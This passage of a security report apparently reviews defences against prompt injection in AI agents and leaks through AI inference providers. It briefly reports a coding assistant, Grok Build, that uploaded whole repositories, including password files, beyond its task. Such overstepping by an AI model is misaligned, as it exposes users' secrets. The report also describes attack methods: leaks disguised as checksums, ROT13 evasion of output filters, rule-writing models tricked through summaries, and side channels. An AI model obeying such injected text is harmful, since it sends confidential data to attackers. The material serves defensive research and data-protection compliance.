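The split is not enough when the program takes the recipient from the untrusted text, such as when the user asks for a reply to an address given in an email. CaMeL therefore also tags every value with its source and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the reader extracts an address from an untrusted email. An injected instruction cannot change the message's subject or body, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. CaMeL's policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call, so a company could write one that refuses to send contract prices to an address with that tag.

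If the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the program and that the interpreter makes only the tool calls its policies allow. It doesn't guarantee that a summary will be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only make the agent produce misleading text.

According to the same paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in 2025 using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL with the same model as both planner and reader and found it much slower than simple defences based on prompts or filters.

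### How FIDES hides untrusted text

The planner in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does, rather than planning the whole task in advance. The software hides anything that would make the context's label stricter, storing it in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see the date of the supplier's email and a variable name in place of the text.

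In the manager's task, the planner asks a separate reader model to compare the contract with the placeholder's contents. The answer goes into a second variable, which the software labels untrusted and readable only by the manager. The planner then calls the email tool with the lawyer's address and the name of the second variable, and the software inserts the answer when it makes the call.

The planner's context is still trusted at that point, and the lawyer's address came from the manager, so the call satisfies the trusted-action rule. That rule can allow untrusted text in the body of a message as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted. If the policy requires only this rule, the lawyer gets the summary, and the supplier's instructions never reach the planner.

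For some tasks, the planner has to know something about an email's contents, such as whether it asks for a meeting. It can have the reader answer yes or no. A policy can treat this answer as safe because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. The planner can also open the variable and read everything, but then its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks many later actions.

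Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the company's data differ only in their secrets and look the same to an outsider. Explicit secrecy requires that applying the steps the agent took to either version gives results that also look the same to the outsider. The agent's steps therefore can't copy a secret into anything the outsider can see.

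The outsider may still learn something from the steps the agent takes. If the agent invites the new supplier to a meeting only when its offer is below the current price, the invitation reveals that the current price is higher than the offer. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

### FIDES's results in 2025

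Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, in four simulated settings, and averaged the results over five runs. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them by hand.)

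An ordinary agent with labels and policy checks also stopped every attack. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text is mainly a way to get more work done under them. The share of tasks completed when nobody attacked shows the cost:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
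| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues call this loss modest. Their most favourable figure, a drop of 6.3%, comes from o1, a stronger model, with the policy checks off, so it doesn't show how much completion falls when every injection is stopped.

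Some failures were by design, since many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is supposed to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variables or opened them unnecessarily. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise expects CaMeL's drawbacks to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. More capable models would then help defenders by making a strict design less of a nuisance, even if they were no better at spotting injections.

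The test's labels favored FIDES. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The zero therefore shows only that the rules work when the labels are right.

### The planner and reader split against cheaper defences

Most companies would rather add a sentence to the agent's instructions than rebuild the agent. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared several such additions with splitting the agent into a planner and a reader. The agent had to summarize a web page while holding a fake secret token that it was allowed to send to only one site. It made one decision in each attempt, and its tools only recorded what it tried to do.

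Ten kinds of blunt attack failed against GPT-4o in all 200 attempts. Rahman and Kim then presented the same leak as routine data handling, for instance by making the token look like a required checksum. These reworded attacks succeeded in 64 of 160 attempts. The researchers tested the confidentiality clauses on GPT-4o and the other defences on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked the token |
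|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No confidentiality clause | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary confidentiality clause | 31.9% (51 of 160) |
| GPT-4o | Clause that lists forbidden actions and adds "in any form" | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-4o | The same list without "in any form" | 48.8% (39 of 80) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign, a version fine-tuned to ignore injections | 32.5% |
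| Llama 3.1 8B | Split between planner and reader | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allow-list of destinations | 0, by design |

The results for the two models can't be ranked against each other. The order of the leaky defences on Llama is also uncertain, because each figure comes from a single run, and two runs of the same GPT-4o test differed by about 8 percentage points (51 and 64 successes in 160 attempts each).

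The clause with "in any form" was the easiest to add of the defences that worked, but it depended on those three words, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that the model doesn't treat as covered. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at the standard kind of injection it was trained on. It failed when the attack looked like part of the task and the model could use tools, because its developers had not trained it for tool use.

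A filter on outgoing text also proved unreliable. Rahman and Kim's improved filter recognised the token in several encodings, but missed it in every attempt when the attacker asked for ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. Labels avoid this problem because they record where a value came from, regardless of how the model encodes it.

The zeros for the split and the allow-list follow from how those defences work, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. With the split, the reader never had access to the token, and the planner never had access to the page. The informative figure would be how often the planner leaked the token by itself during the blunt attacks, but the paper gives this as zero in 100 attempts in one place and one in 100 in another. The agent also remained mostly useful with the split, as nine of ten summaries of harmless pages still covered the main points.

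Summarizing a web page is an easy case because the task doesn't need the secret. To compare an offer with a contract, one model has to read both, so that model would see the confidential price and the injection together. Only its lack of tools and the labels on its answer would then prevent a leak. Rahman and Kim did not build those labels or CaMeL's interpreter, so their result supports the split but provides little evidence about the rest of CaMeL.

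### An attack adapted to the rules

The 2025 tests of CaMeL and FIDES used fixed attacks, but most model-level defences have failed against attacks adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested a related design, Progent, against adaptive attacks. In Progent, a language model derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces the list. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent does not track where the data in a call came from.

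The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with all the attacks for that setting, and ran everything three times. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack presented the malicious action as already authorised, to get the model writing the rules to permit it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

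The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The softer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the attack was weak and the test reveals little about how well Progent works. In the office setting, no attack worked even without a defence, so the evidence comes only from banking and Slack. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

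Neither CaMeL nor FIDES lets a model write its policies from text that an attacker can influence, so an adaptive attack on either would have to work differently. The attacker could, for example, look for mislabeled data or for a harmful result that the policies permit.

### Leaks without an injection

An outsider can also ask the assistant for confidential information in a way that doesn't sound like a request. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In the first, the outsider invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page. In the second, the outsider lists true and false statements and asks the assistant to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. In the third, the outsider splits the request between an email and a shared page so that neither looks suspicious alone.

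The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant. Against five prompt-based defences, the three attacks revealed between 13% and 90% of the sensitive items, depending on the attack and the defence.

Their own defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner, and its software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It cut the leak rates to between 0.5% and 2.3%. The assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack revealed 34.7% of sensitive items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal.

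Shim and colleagues did not test CaMeL or FIDES. They dismiss FIDES partly because, they say, the language model enforces its policies, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary software enforces them.

### Labels that spread until little is permitted

In the manager's example, two documents were enough to stop the agent from sending anything. FlowSeal faces a severe form of this problem, because once its assistant has read a protected record, the software treats everything the assistant writes as possibly derived from that record. A separate model, which doesn't see the conversation, then decides whether the outgoing text actually reveals anything protected.

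When Shim and colleagues replaced this checking model with a rule that always blocks, the assistant completed no harmless tasks. Every recipient in these tests was unknown to the software, and the records' owners ignored requests for permission. A rule that always allows raised the leak rate of the shared-page attack from 0.5% to 24.9%. Labels alone were therefore not enough, and the good results depended on the checking model's judgement. Most of that model's errors were failures to detect paraphrased secrets.

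FlowSeal also withheld information it should have released. When the owner was willing to consent, it disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, while the prompt-based defences available for comparison disclosed between 61% and 86%. FlowSeal often failed to ask for consent.

CaMeL and FIDES limit the spread by hiding untrusted text, though FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair because FIDES had to finish without any human approval while the ordinary agent could do anything. Real products often ask the user before taking risky actions.

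They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent finished without needing approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini and averaging five runs:

- An agent that must ask before every action with consequences finished 24.3%.
- The same agent with labels, which asks only when an action breaks a rule, finished 35.5%.
- FIDES finished 50.1%.
- Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%.

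Prudentia's planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that doesn't violate the policies. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, that is, to declare it trustworthy. If the user endorses an email with ten tasks, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

The reply is convincing for companies that would otherwise rely on approvals. Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, and people may check requests more carefully if they see fewer of them. But the count depends on users making the right decision each time. If the manager overlooks an injection in the endorsed email, the agent will treat the attacker's instructions as trusted too.

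### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to label the company's data and decide which rule applies to each tool. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules are enough for most practical cases. Costa and colleagues covered every tool in their test with only three general policies, all based on these two rules. A company would therefore not have to write a policy for every task.

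It would still have to classify its tools, which is difficult. In the attack that asked the assistant to delete false statements, the outsider learned something from every deletion. A permitted-flow rule would block this attack only if someone had realised that deleting a line on a shared page sends information to everyone who can read the page.

Labels can also be missing, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but would block more work until the company had labelled its archive. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector finds no injection in it. This would reduce the labelling work, but security would again depend on a model that an attacker can fool.

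Progent avoids much of the manual work by having a model write the rules, but those rules are only as reliable as the text the model reads. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined what happens when a conversation gets too long and the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In all 1,108 automatic cases they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the summary appeared in the position of a user message, so a system like Progent would treat it as the user's own words.

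They then tested a version of Progent that writes new rules for each request. The user had named the right account for the rent, but a notice from the attacker mentioned a different one. Rules based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Rules based on the user's words never allowed this.

The researchers' fix authenticates each user message on arrival and passes it on unchanged. With the fix, none of the attacker's actions went through in 40 attacked test sessions. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES, but both designs also trust the user's request. Software that labelled a summary as the user's words would undermine both designs in the same way, as would a user who pasted a stranger's text into the request.

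### Recipients who should not be on the list

The permitted-flow rule checks whether a recipient is on the list of readers, but it doesn't check whether the list is right. If a colleague copies a supplier into an internal email by mistake, FIDES, which takes the readers from the address fields, treats the supplier as a permitted reader of that email. The supplier already has the email, but the agent could now also send the supplier a summary of it. The list can also be too short because, as Costa and colleagues concede, people may have shared an email more widely than its address fields show.

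The list also has to identify people or accounts. A policy that names only a website can fail the way Cowork's allow-list did, when the permitted site stored the file in the attacker's account.

Sometimes the right recipient appears only in a document, as when an invoice gives the account number to pay. Fei and colleagues prove that a system that sees only the text, with no record of who wrote it, can accept genuine records more often than forged ones only to the extent that the two look different. The largest possible gap between the two acceptance rates is the total variation distance between genuine and forged records, the same measure that Pant and colleagues used for trusted and untrusted vectors. A careful forgery reduces that distance to zero, so a company has to authenticate the invoice's source or have an employee check the account number.

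### Covert channels

CaMeL's designers found two working side channels (ways to infer a secret from a system's behaviour) in their own system. Narisetty and colleagues report that one relies on indirect dependencies between values and the other on errors that an attacker triggers. CaMeL's implementation reduces a third channel, based on timing. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover the order of tool calls, the timing of requests or the size of network packets.

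Costa and colleagues reply that web browsers and phone privacy tools have accepted the same compromise because a stricter guarantee would make them nearly unusable. The compromise seems reasonable for whole documents, because an attacker would have to visibly change the agent's behavior for every few bits stolen. But a single price takes only about ten bits, as the example of the 1,000 links showed, so a company with a few short, very valuable secrets should keep them out of the agent's reach.

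### Use in products

There is little evidence that companies use either design in products. Microsoft has published FIDES with a tutorial, and Shim and colleagues describe it as an interactive demonstration notebook built on Microsoft's toolkit for developing agents. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, cite GitHub Copilot Chat as an example of the protections in current products. In the programming tool VS Code, Copilot Chat can read without the user's approval but needs it for other tool calls.

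The ReLeak attacks also suggest that Microsoft 365 Copilot did not apply such rules everywhere in 2026. In each attack, Copilot read an outsider's email and then sent that outsider internal information, which the permitted-flow rule forbids. To stop the attacks, the rule would have had to cover image addresses, links in generated files and code in the sandbox as well as messages.

The work involved may be part of the reason. According to Narisetty and colleagues, developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL and adopt a new planner to use FIDES, but they can put Progent in front of an existing agent. A company that builds its own agents could start with the cruder rule suggested earlier for Copilot, which is to block outgoing requests once untrusted text enters the context. Under that rule, the manager would have to send the summary to the lawyer personally.

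## The Dragos test of where submitted text ends up

CaMeL and FIDES check what an agent sends through its tools. They don't check the text that the agent's software sends to the model, because the model has to read documents to work with them. Unless a company runs the model on its own machines, that text goes to at least one outside business and often to several. On 19 November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, published a test of what happens to text sent to these businesses. He had put fake secrets into almost two million requests to AI services, and strangers used some of the secrets.

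In the ChatGPT, Copilot and Cowork cases, researchers attacked their own test accounts. Moore only set out bait, and people took it on their own initiative.

### The companies behind a request

Suppose the purchasing manager compares contracts with a program from a small software firm that has no model of its own. The program may send the contracts to a router, a service that gives developers access to many models through one interface. OpenRouter is a large one. The router passes the text, possibly through a reseller, to a model host, a company that runs models on its own computers. The host may forward the request to the model's developer. Encryption protects the text between companies, but each company decrypts it and can read it.

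The manager probably knows only the software firm, and even that firm may not know the whole chain, which can change from one request to the next. When OpenRouter (2025) announced new funding, it advertised automatic failover across more than 50 providers, so that another host takes over when one is down. Software firms also change hosts to save money. PromptArmor's *Vendors adding Fireworks?* describes vendors turning to cheaper models from outside the United States, which PromptArmor detects by watching which hosts they use. Developers sometimes lengthen the chain themselves to get better records. Cloudflare's help page *OpenRouter* explains how to do this by putting Cloudflare's gateway in front of OpenRouter, which adds another company that handles the text.

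Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Moore tried to map these chains using error messages, which can contain another company's error message, and image addresses, which reveal the machine that downloads the image. He mapped about 2,000 routes, but hundreds included a system he could not identify, so an ordinary customer has little chance of naming every company on a route.

Very cheap access to AI services is especially suspect. According to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, criminals resell stolen access through intermediary servers, often at a steep discount. The buyer has no contract with the company that runs the model, and the criminals' server can copy every request.

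### How the canary tokens worked

A canary token is a unique fake secret that raises an alert when anyone uses it. NVIDIA says on its developer site that well-placed tokens cause few false alarms and need almost no maintenance. One common kind is a unique host name that triggers the alert after a single DNS lookup.

Moore's requests contained unique web addresses, host names, login details and links to private code repositories. They also contained genuine keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. This meant that when somebody tried a key, Moore could tell which request had leaked, when he had sent it and by which route.

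AWS keys are good bait for detecting theft because thieves test them automatically. In a separate case, *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how someone stole 53 canary keys from a group of decoy web servers over six days. The thief tried to use them to run an AI model within ten seconds of each theft.

### What happened to the secrets

Moore ran the test from July to November. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, at least three model hosts showed signs of a break-in. In the most serious case, thieves stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some of them within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. UA.News reports that the thieves looked through file storage and two AWS services that hold passwords, and tried to switch on AI models. They also tried to add their own users,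 which could have kept them in the account after its owner replaced the stolen key. Under30CEO dates the theft to the second half of October and says none of the three hosts knew of a problem until Dragos told them.

The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore inferred that someone was copying requests as they entered the host's infrastructure. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

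Other secrets leaked through resellers. Several resellers could view and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging functions, without exploiting a flaw. Moore traced these leaks by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and checking which routes led to someone using a secret.

The third problem concerned zero data retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, so the setting evidently gave little protection on these routes. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names the laboratory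 as MiniMax. Some of the requests had reached it through hosts in the United States that resold its models.

Software can open a link while it is still processing the request, so an opened link does not by itself prove that anyone broke a retention promise. A long delay before the link is opened is better evidence. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several other devices opened later, so somebody must have kept a copy.

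Even a provider that keeps its promise can offer little protection against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. Moore also warns that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop", so the next company to receive the text may never apply it.

### What the model hosts disclosed

OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it would adopt Moore's method for continuous testing. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December.

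ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* is more careful, noting that these companies published disclosures but that nobody has officially linked them to the removals. The disclosures, as ENTER.CO summarises them, describe quite different failures:

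| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Some from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that processed requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

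The disclosures give Dragos's account some outside support. They also go further than a test with bait can, because Together AI acknowledges in its disclosure that stored prompts were stolen.

If Together AI had not stored the samples, the outsider could not have downloaded them. A ban on storage would not have kept the attacker off Phala's server or corrected Novita's routing, which sent text to another company with no thief involved. The companies advise customers to replace any passwords or keys in the affected prompts. That works for a password, but the purchasing manager can't replace a competitor's price, and a clinic can't replace a patient's blood results.

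### What the test cannot show

A stolen token shows which route a request took, but not who leaked it. If the request passed through a router, a reseller and a host, any of the three could have leaked the token, as could an employee or intruder at any of them. Sending the same request by several routes narrows the search. If a secret leaks through one reseller but not through another that uses the same host, the first reseller is the obvious suspect, though it may have used a further intermediary that Moore couldn't see.

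The test also doesn't measure how often anyone reads ordinary documents. The overall rate of 200 keys in two million requests, or one in 10,000, is not the risk to a given contract, because the thefts were concentrated at a few hosts. An intruder there may have copied nearly everything for a few days and nothing before or after. The overall rate depends mostly on how many requests Moore happened to send to those hosts.

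Also, the alarm goes off only if someone uses the secret. A contract contains nothing to log in to, so a competitor who reads it leaves no trace. The number of alarms is therefore a minimum for the number of requests that somebody copied, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

### Mapping the suppliers

A company can apply the same idea to its own documents, starting with a list of every business that receives them. For each AI product, it should ask the vendor which companies process the text, where they process it, how long each keeps it, and whether the vendor can switch companies without notice. Contracts can require vendors to answer. The company should update the list regularly because vendors change hosts.

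The list may show that the chain is longer than it needs to be. Moore recommends running models on the company's own equipment where possible, and otherwise buying directly from a major provider. Self-hosting is expensive. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee of the security vendor Zentera Systems also calls it a false comfort for anyone who thinks it solves the whole problem, because it makes the company's own staff responsible for security.

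A company that stays with a router can choose the hosts itself instead of accepting the default pool, but it then loses some automatic failover, so its program may stop working when the chosen hosts are down. OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) shows that since May customers have also been able to set zero retention separately for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the remaining providers. The Dragos results are a good reason to test that setting before relying on it.

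### Planting tokens in test documents

To test the contract-comparison program, the company could write an imaginary supply contract that contains a canary link and a fake AWS key, then upload it as the manager would. Each product, route and privacy setting needs a document with its own tokens, and someone has to record which document went where and when. The company could also leave one marked contract in the archive and never send it to an AI service. If that contract's token goes off, the leak is probably in the archive.

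Some alarms will be harmless, because a virus scanner may open the link, or the assistant may open it while answering. The company can check whether its own scanners open the link by testing a document before uploading it. An attempt to log in with the key is much less likely to have a harmless explanation.

A token that triggers no alert can also mislead. Some services remove anything that looks like a password or key from a prompt, so the fake key would never reach the host, and the test would appear to show that the host was safe. Including a link as well as a key reduces this risk.

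A few test documents prove little if no alarm sounds. Suppose an intruder at a host copies and tries one key in 100. By the formula for repeated attacks, ten independent tokens give about a 10% chance of at least one alarm, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. The company should also spread the tokens over months, since Phala's break-in may have lasted only two days. It should keep watching old tokens too, because Dragos saw visits to some links months after a single request.

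FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of an AI governance framework, recommends canaries for detecting leaks of proprietary data sent to outside models. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding marks in documents so that software can recognise the documents before an AI service reads them. The software could then stop an upload, whereas Moore's tokens reveal a leak only afterwards. But it has to run somewhere on the document's route to the AI service, and a reseller who misuses prompts is unlikely to install it.

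### Comparing outgoing requests with the expected flows

Tokens show what happens to text after it leaves the company. To see what leaves, the company needs a log of its agents' tool calls and outgoing requests, including name lookups. A useful entry records the time, the agent's session, the person it was working for, the files it read, the destination, the account there and the amount of data. The account matters because the property file in the Cowork demonstration went to a stranger's account at an approved address. Obsidian Security, a vendor, argues that a list of an agent's calls is "noise" unless it shows who invoked the agent and what the agent had authority to do.

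The company then writes down what each task should look like. When the manager compares contracts, a handful of files should go from cloud storage to the software firm, and a summary should come back. An email to an outsider, an upload to an unknown account or a session that opens 4,000 contracts doesn't fit that description, and somebody should find out why. Nobody has to recognise a prompt injection to make this check, but the company has to update the descriptions as people find new uses for the program, or staff will get used to ignoring the alarms.

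The comparison can also catch disclosures that involve no attacker. The software vendor Unless describes one involving Grok Build, a coding assistant from the AI company xAI. The assistant uploaded whole code repositories to cloud storage, including files containing passwords and keys, whether or not it had read those files for its task, and even when the user had switched off the privacy setting. xAI disabled the feature after complaints. The vendor sells AI products itself, and its short account doesn't include the number of users affected. A developer who compared the size of the upload with the few files the assistant needed could have noticed the problem. A canary key in the password file would have revealed it only if somebody had later tried to use the key.

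A customer can keep such a log only for traffic that crosses its own network or for agents it runs itself. For an assistant on the vendor's servers, the customer depends on the records the vendor provides. No customer can log the step from a reseller to a host, so planted tokens are the main independent check on that step.

### Logs as a second archive

A log that contains full prompts is a collection of confidential documents. The resellers in Moore's test misused this kind of record, and the samples stolen from Together AI were stored prompts. If the purchasing manager's company keeps every prompt for its audit, a thief who can't get into the contract archive may still find summaries of the most valuable passages in the log.

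However, keeping no prompts at all can make misuse harder to investigate. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes criminals running AI models with credentials stolen from AWS customers. AWS does not log prompts and replies by default, and none of these customers had changed the setting, so they could not see what the criminals had done with the models.

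For most audits, the company doesn't need the text. It can record who sent which file where, and identify the file by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If a contract later leaks, an investigator can calculate the leaked copy's hash and look for a match in the log. A plain hash doesn't hide something as short as a price, because a thief can calculate the hashes of all likely prices and compare them with the one in the log. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret kept outside the log, prevents this.

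Full text is worth recording for the test accounts, because every contract in them is imaginary. If investigators also need the full text of real work, the company can store it separately, limit access to a few people and delete it automatically after a fixed period. The company should keep records that contain no text for longer, because a company that deleted its routing records after a week could not have traced the link that someone in China opened on the 24th day.

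## Legal duties and official guidance for organisations

An organisation that learns of a document leak from a log or a planted token may have only days to report it, and the rules are especially strict for health data. Suppose a clinic in Spain uses an AI assistant that can open its folder of laboratory results. A patient brings a PDF from an outside laboratory, and a nurse asks the assistant to summarise it. Hidden instructions in the PDF make the assistant send 40 other patients' results to a stranger's server.

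Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. The assistant's vendor is a processor, which handles data on the clinic's behalf. The clinic has had a personal data breach even though nobody broke into a server, because the GDPR's definition includes any unauthorised disclosure that results from a security failure.

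### Security, the contract and the impact assessment

Article 32 requires both the clinic and the vendor to take security measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to patients. The article mentions encryption and regular testing but doesn't prescribe particular settings. In a 2023 judgment about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. A clinic that gave its assistant access to every patient's results and the open internet would struggle to prove this, especially if the vendor offered something like Lockdown Mode.

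Article 28 requires the clinic to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees and to have a written contract with them. The vendor may process the results only on the clinic's documented instructions and must allow audits. It needs the clinic's authorisation to bring in another company, must impose the same duties on that company, and stays liable to the clinic for that company's failures. The clinic therefore has a legal basis for demanding the list of suppliers that HD Moore found hard to reconstruct from outside. If a nurse uses a personal account instead, there is probably no such contract.

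Some services that an agent contacts are not processors. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains how Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, distinguishes processors from other services. A service that processes personal data to give the agent its functions is typically a processor, but a query to another organisation's register may be a disclosure from one controller to another. The clinic has to work out which applies to each connector.

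Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. A hospital needs one, but a doctor practising alone may not. The assessment describes the processing, its risks and the planned safeguards. If a high risk would remain even with those safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

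Organisations may need to reassess compliance once an AI assistant can use tools. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) says that adding an agent will often change the processing enough to require this. An organisation also can't blame the software for acting on its own. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, regards an agent as a technical means of processing, so whoever deploys it and determines its purposes remains responsible.

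### Telling the authority and the patients

Under Article 33, the clinic must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply details in stages. Under Article 34, it must also tell the patients, in plain language and without undue delay, if the risk to them is high, as it almost certainly would be if a stranger obtained forty people's named blood results.

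To notify the right patients, the clinic has to know which files the assistant opened and what it sent. Without a log, it may have to treat the whole folder as stolen and needlessly alarm thousands of people.

If the vendor discovers the breach first, it must tell the clinic without undue delay. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, so the clinic should put one in the contract. This duty applies only to breaches, not to flaws that might lead to one. Microsoft's customers had no right under Article 33 to hear about EchoLeak during the four months before the fix, because Microsoft knew of no customer whose data had leaked.

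These deadlines had not changed by November 2026, although the EU was working on amendments. On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a position that would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 and require them to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The Council can negotiate with the European Parliament only once Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

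The proposal would make little difference to the clinic in this example, apart from the extra day. It would matter more for minor leaks, such as an assistant putting one patient's appointment time into a search query. The clinic would no longer have to report these, so authorities would learn less about how often assistants leak data.

The Council also wants to clarify when data count as personal if a code has replaced the patient's name. According to Lewis Silkin, coded results could still be personal data for the clinic and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify the patients. Removing names before an upload would therefore not free the vendor from its duties, though it would make the results much less useful to a thief.

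### Health data in the United States

An American clinic has similar duties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The Security Rule requires the clinic to analyse the risks to electronic health data and to use safeguards such as access controls and activity records. A vendor that handles the data for the clinic is a "business associate" and must sign an agreement that limits what it may do with the data. The vendor needs such agreements with its own subcontractors, and regulators can penalise it directly for poor security.

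The deadlines are much longer than in Europe. The clinic has to tell patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the clinic has to tell the government within the same 60 days. It may report a smaller breach, such as a leak of 40 patients' results, up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally doesn't protect patients who upload their own results to a personal chatbot account. In Europe, the GDPR would still apply to the chatbot's vendor.

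### What the AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes preventing, detecting and responding to manipulated training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A PDF with hidden instructions is one such input, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. These duties fall on the company that provides the system. An organisation that uses it, such as a clinic, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

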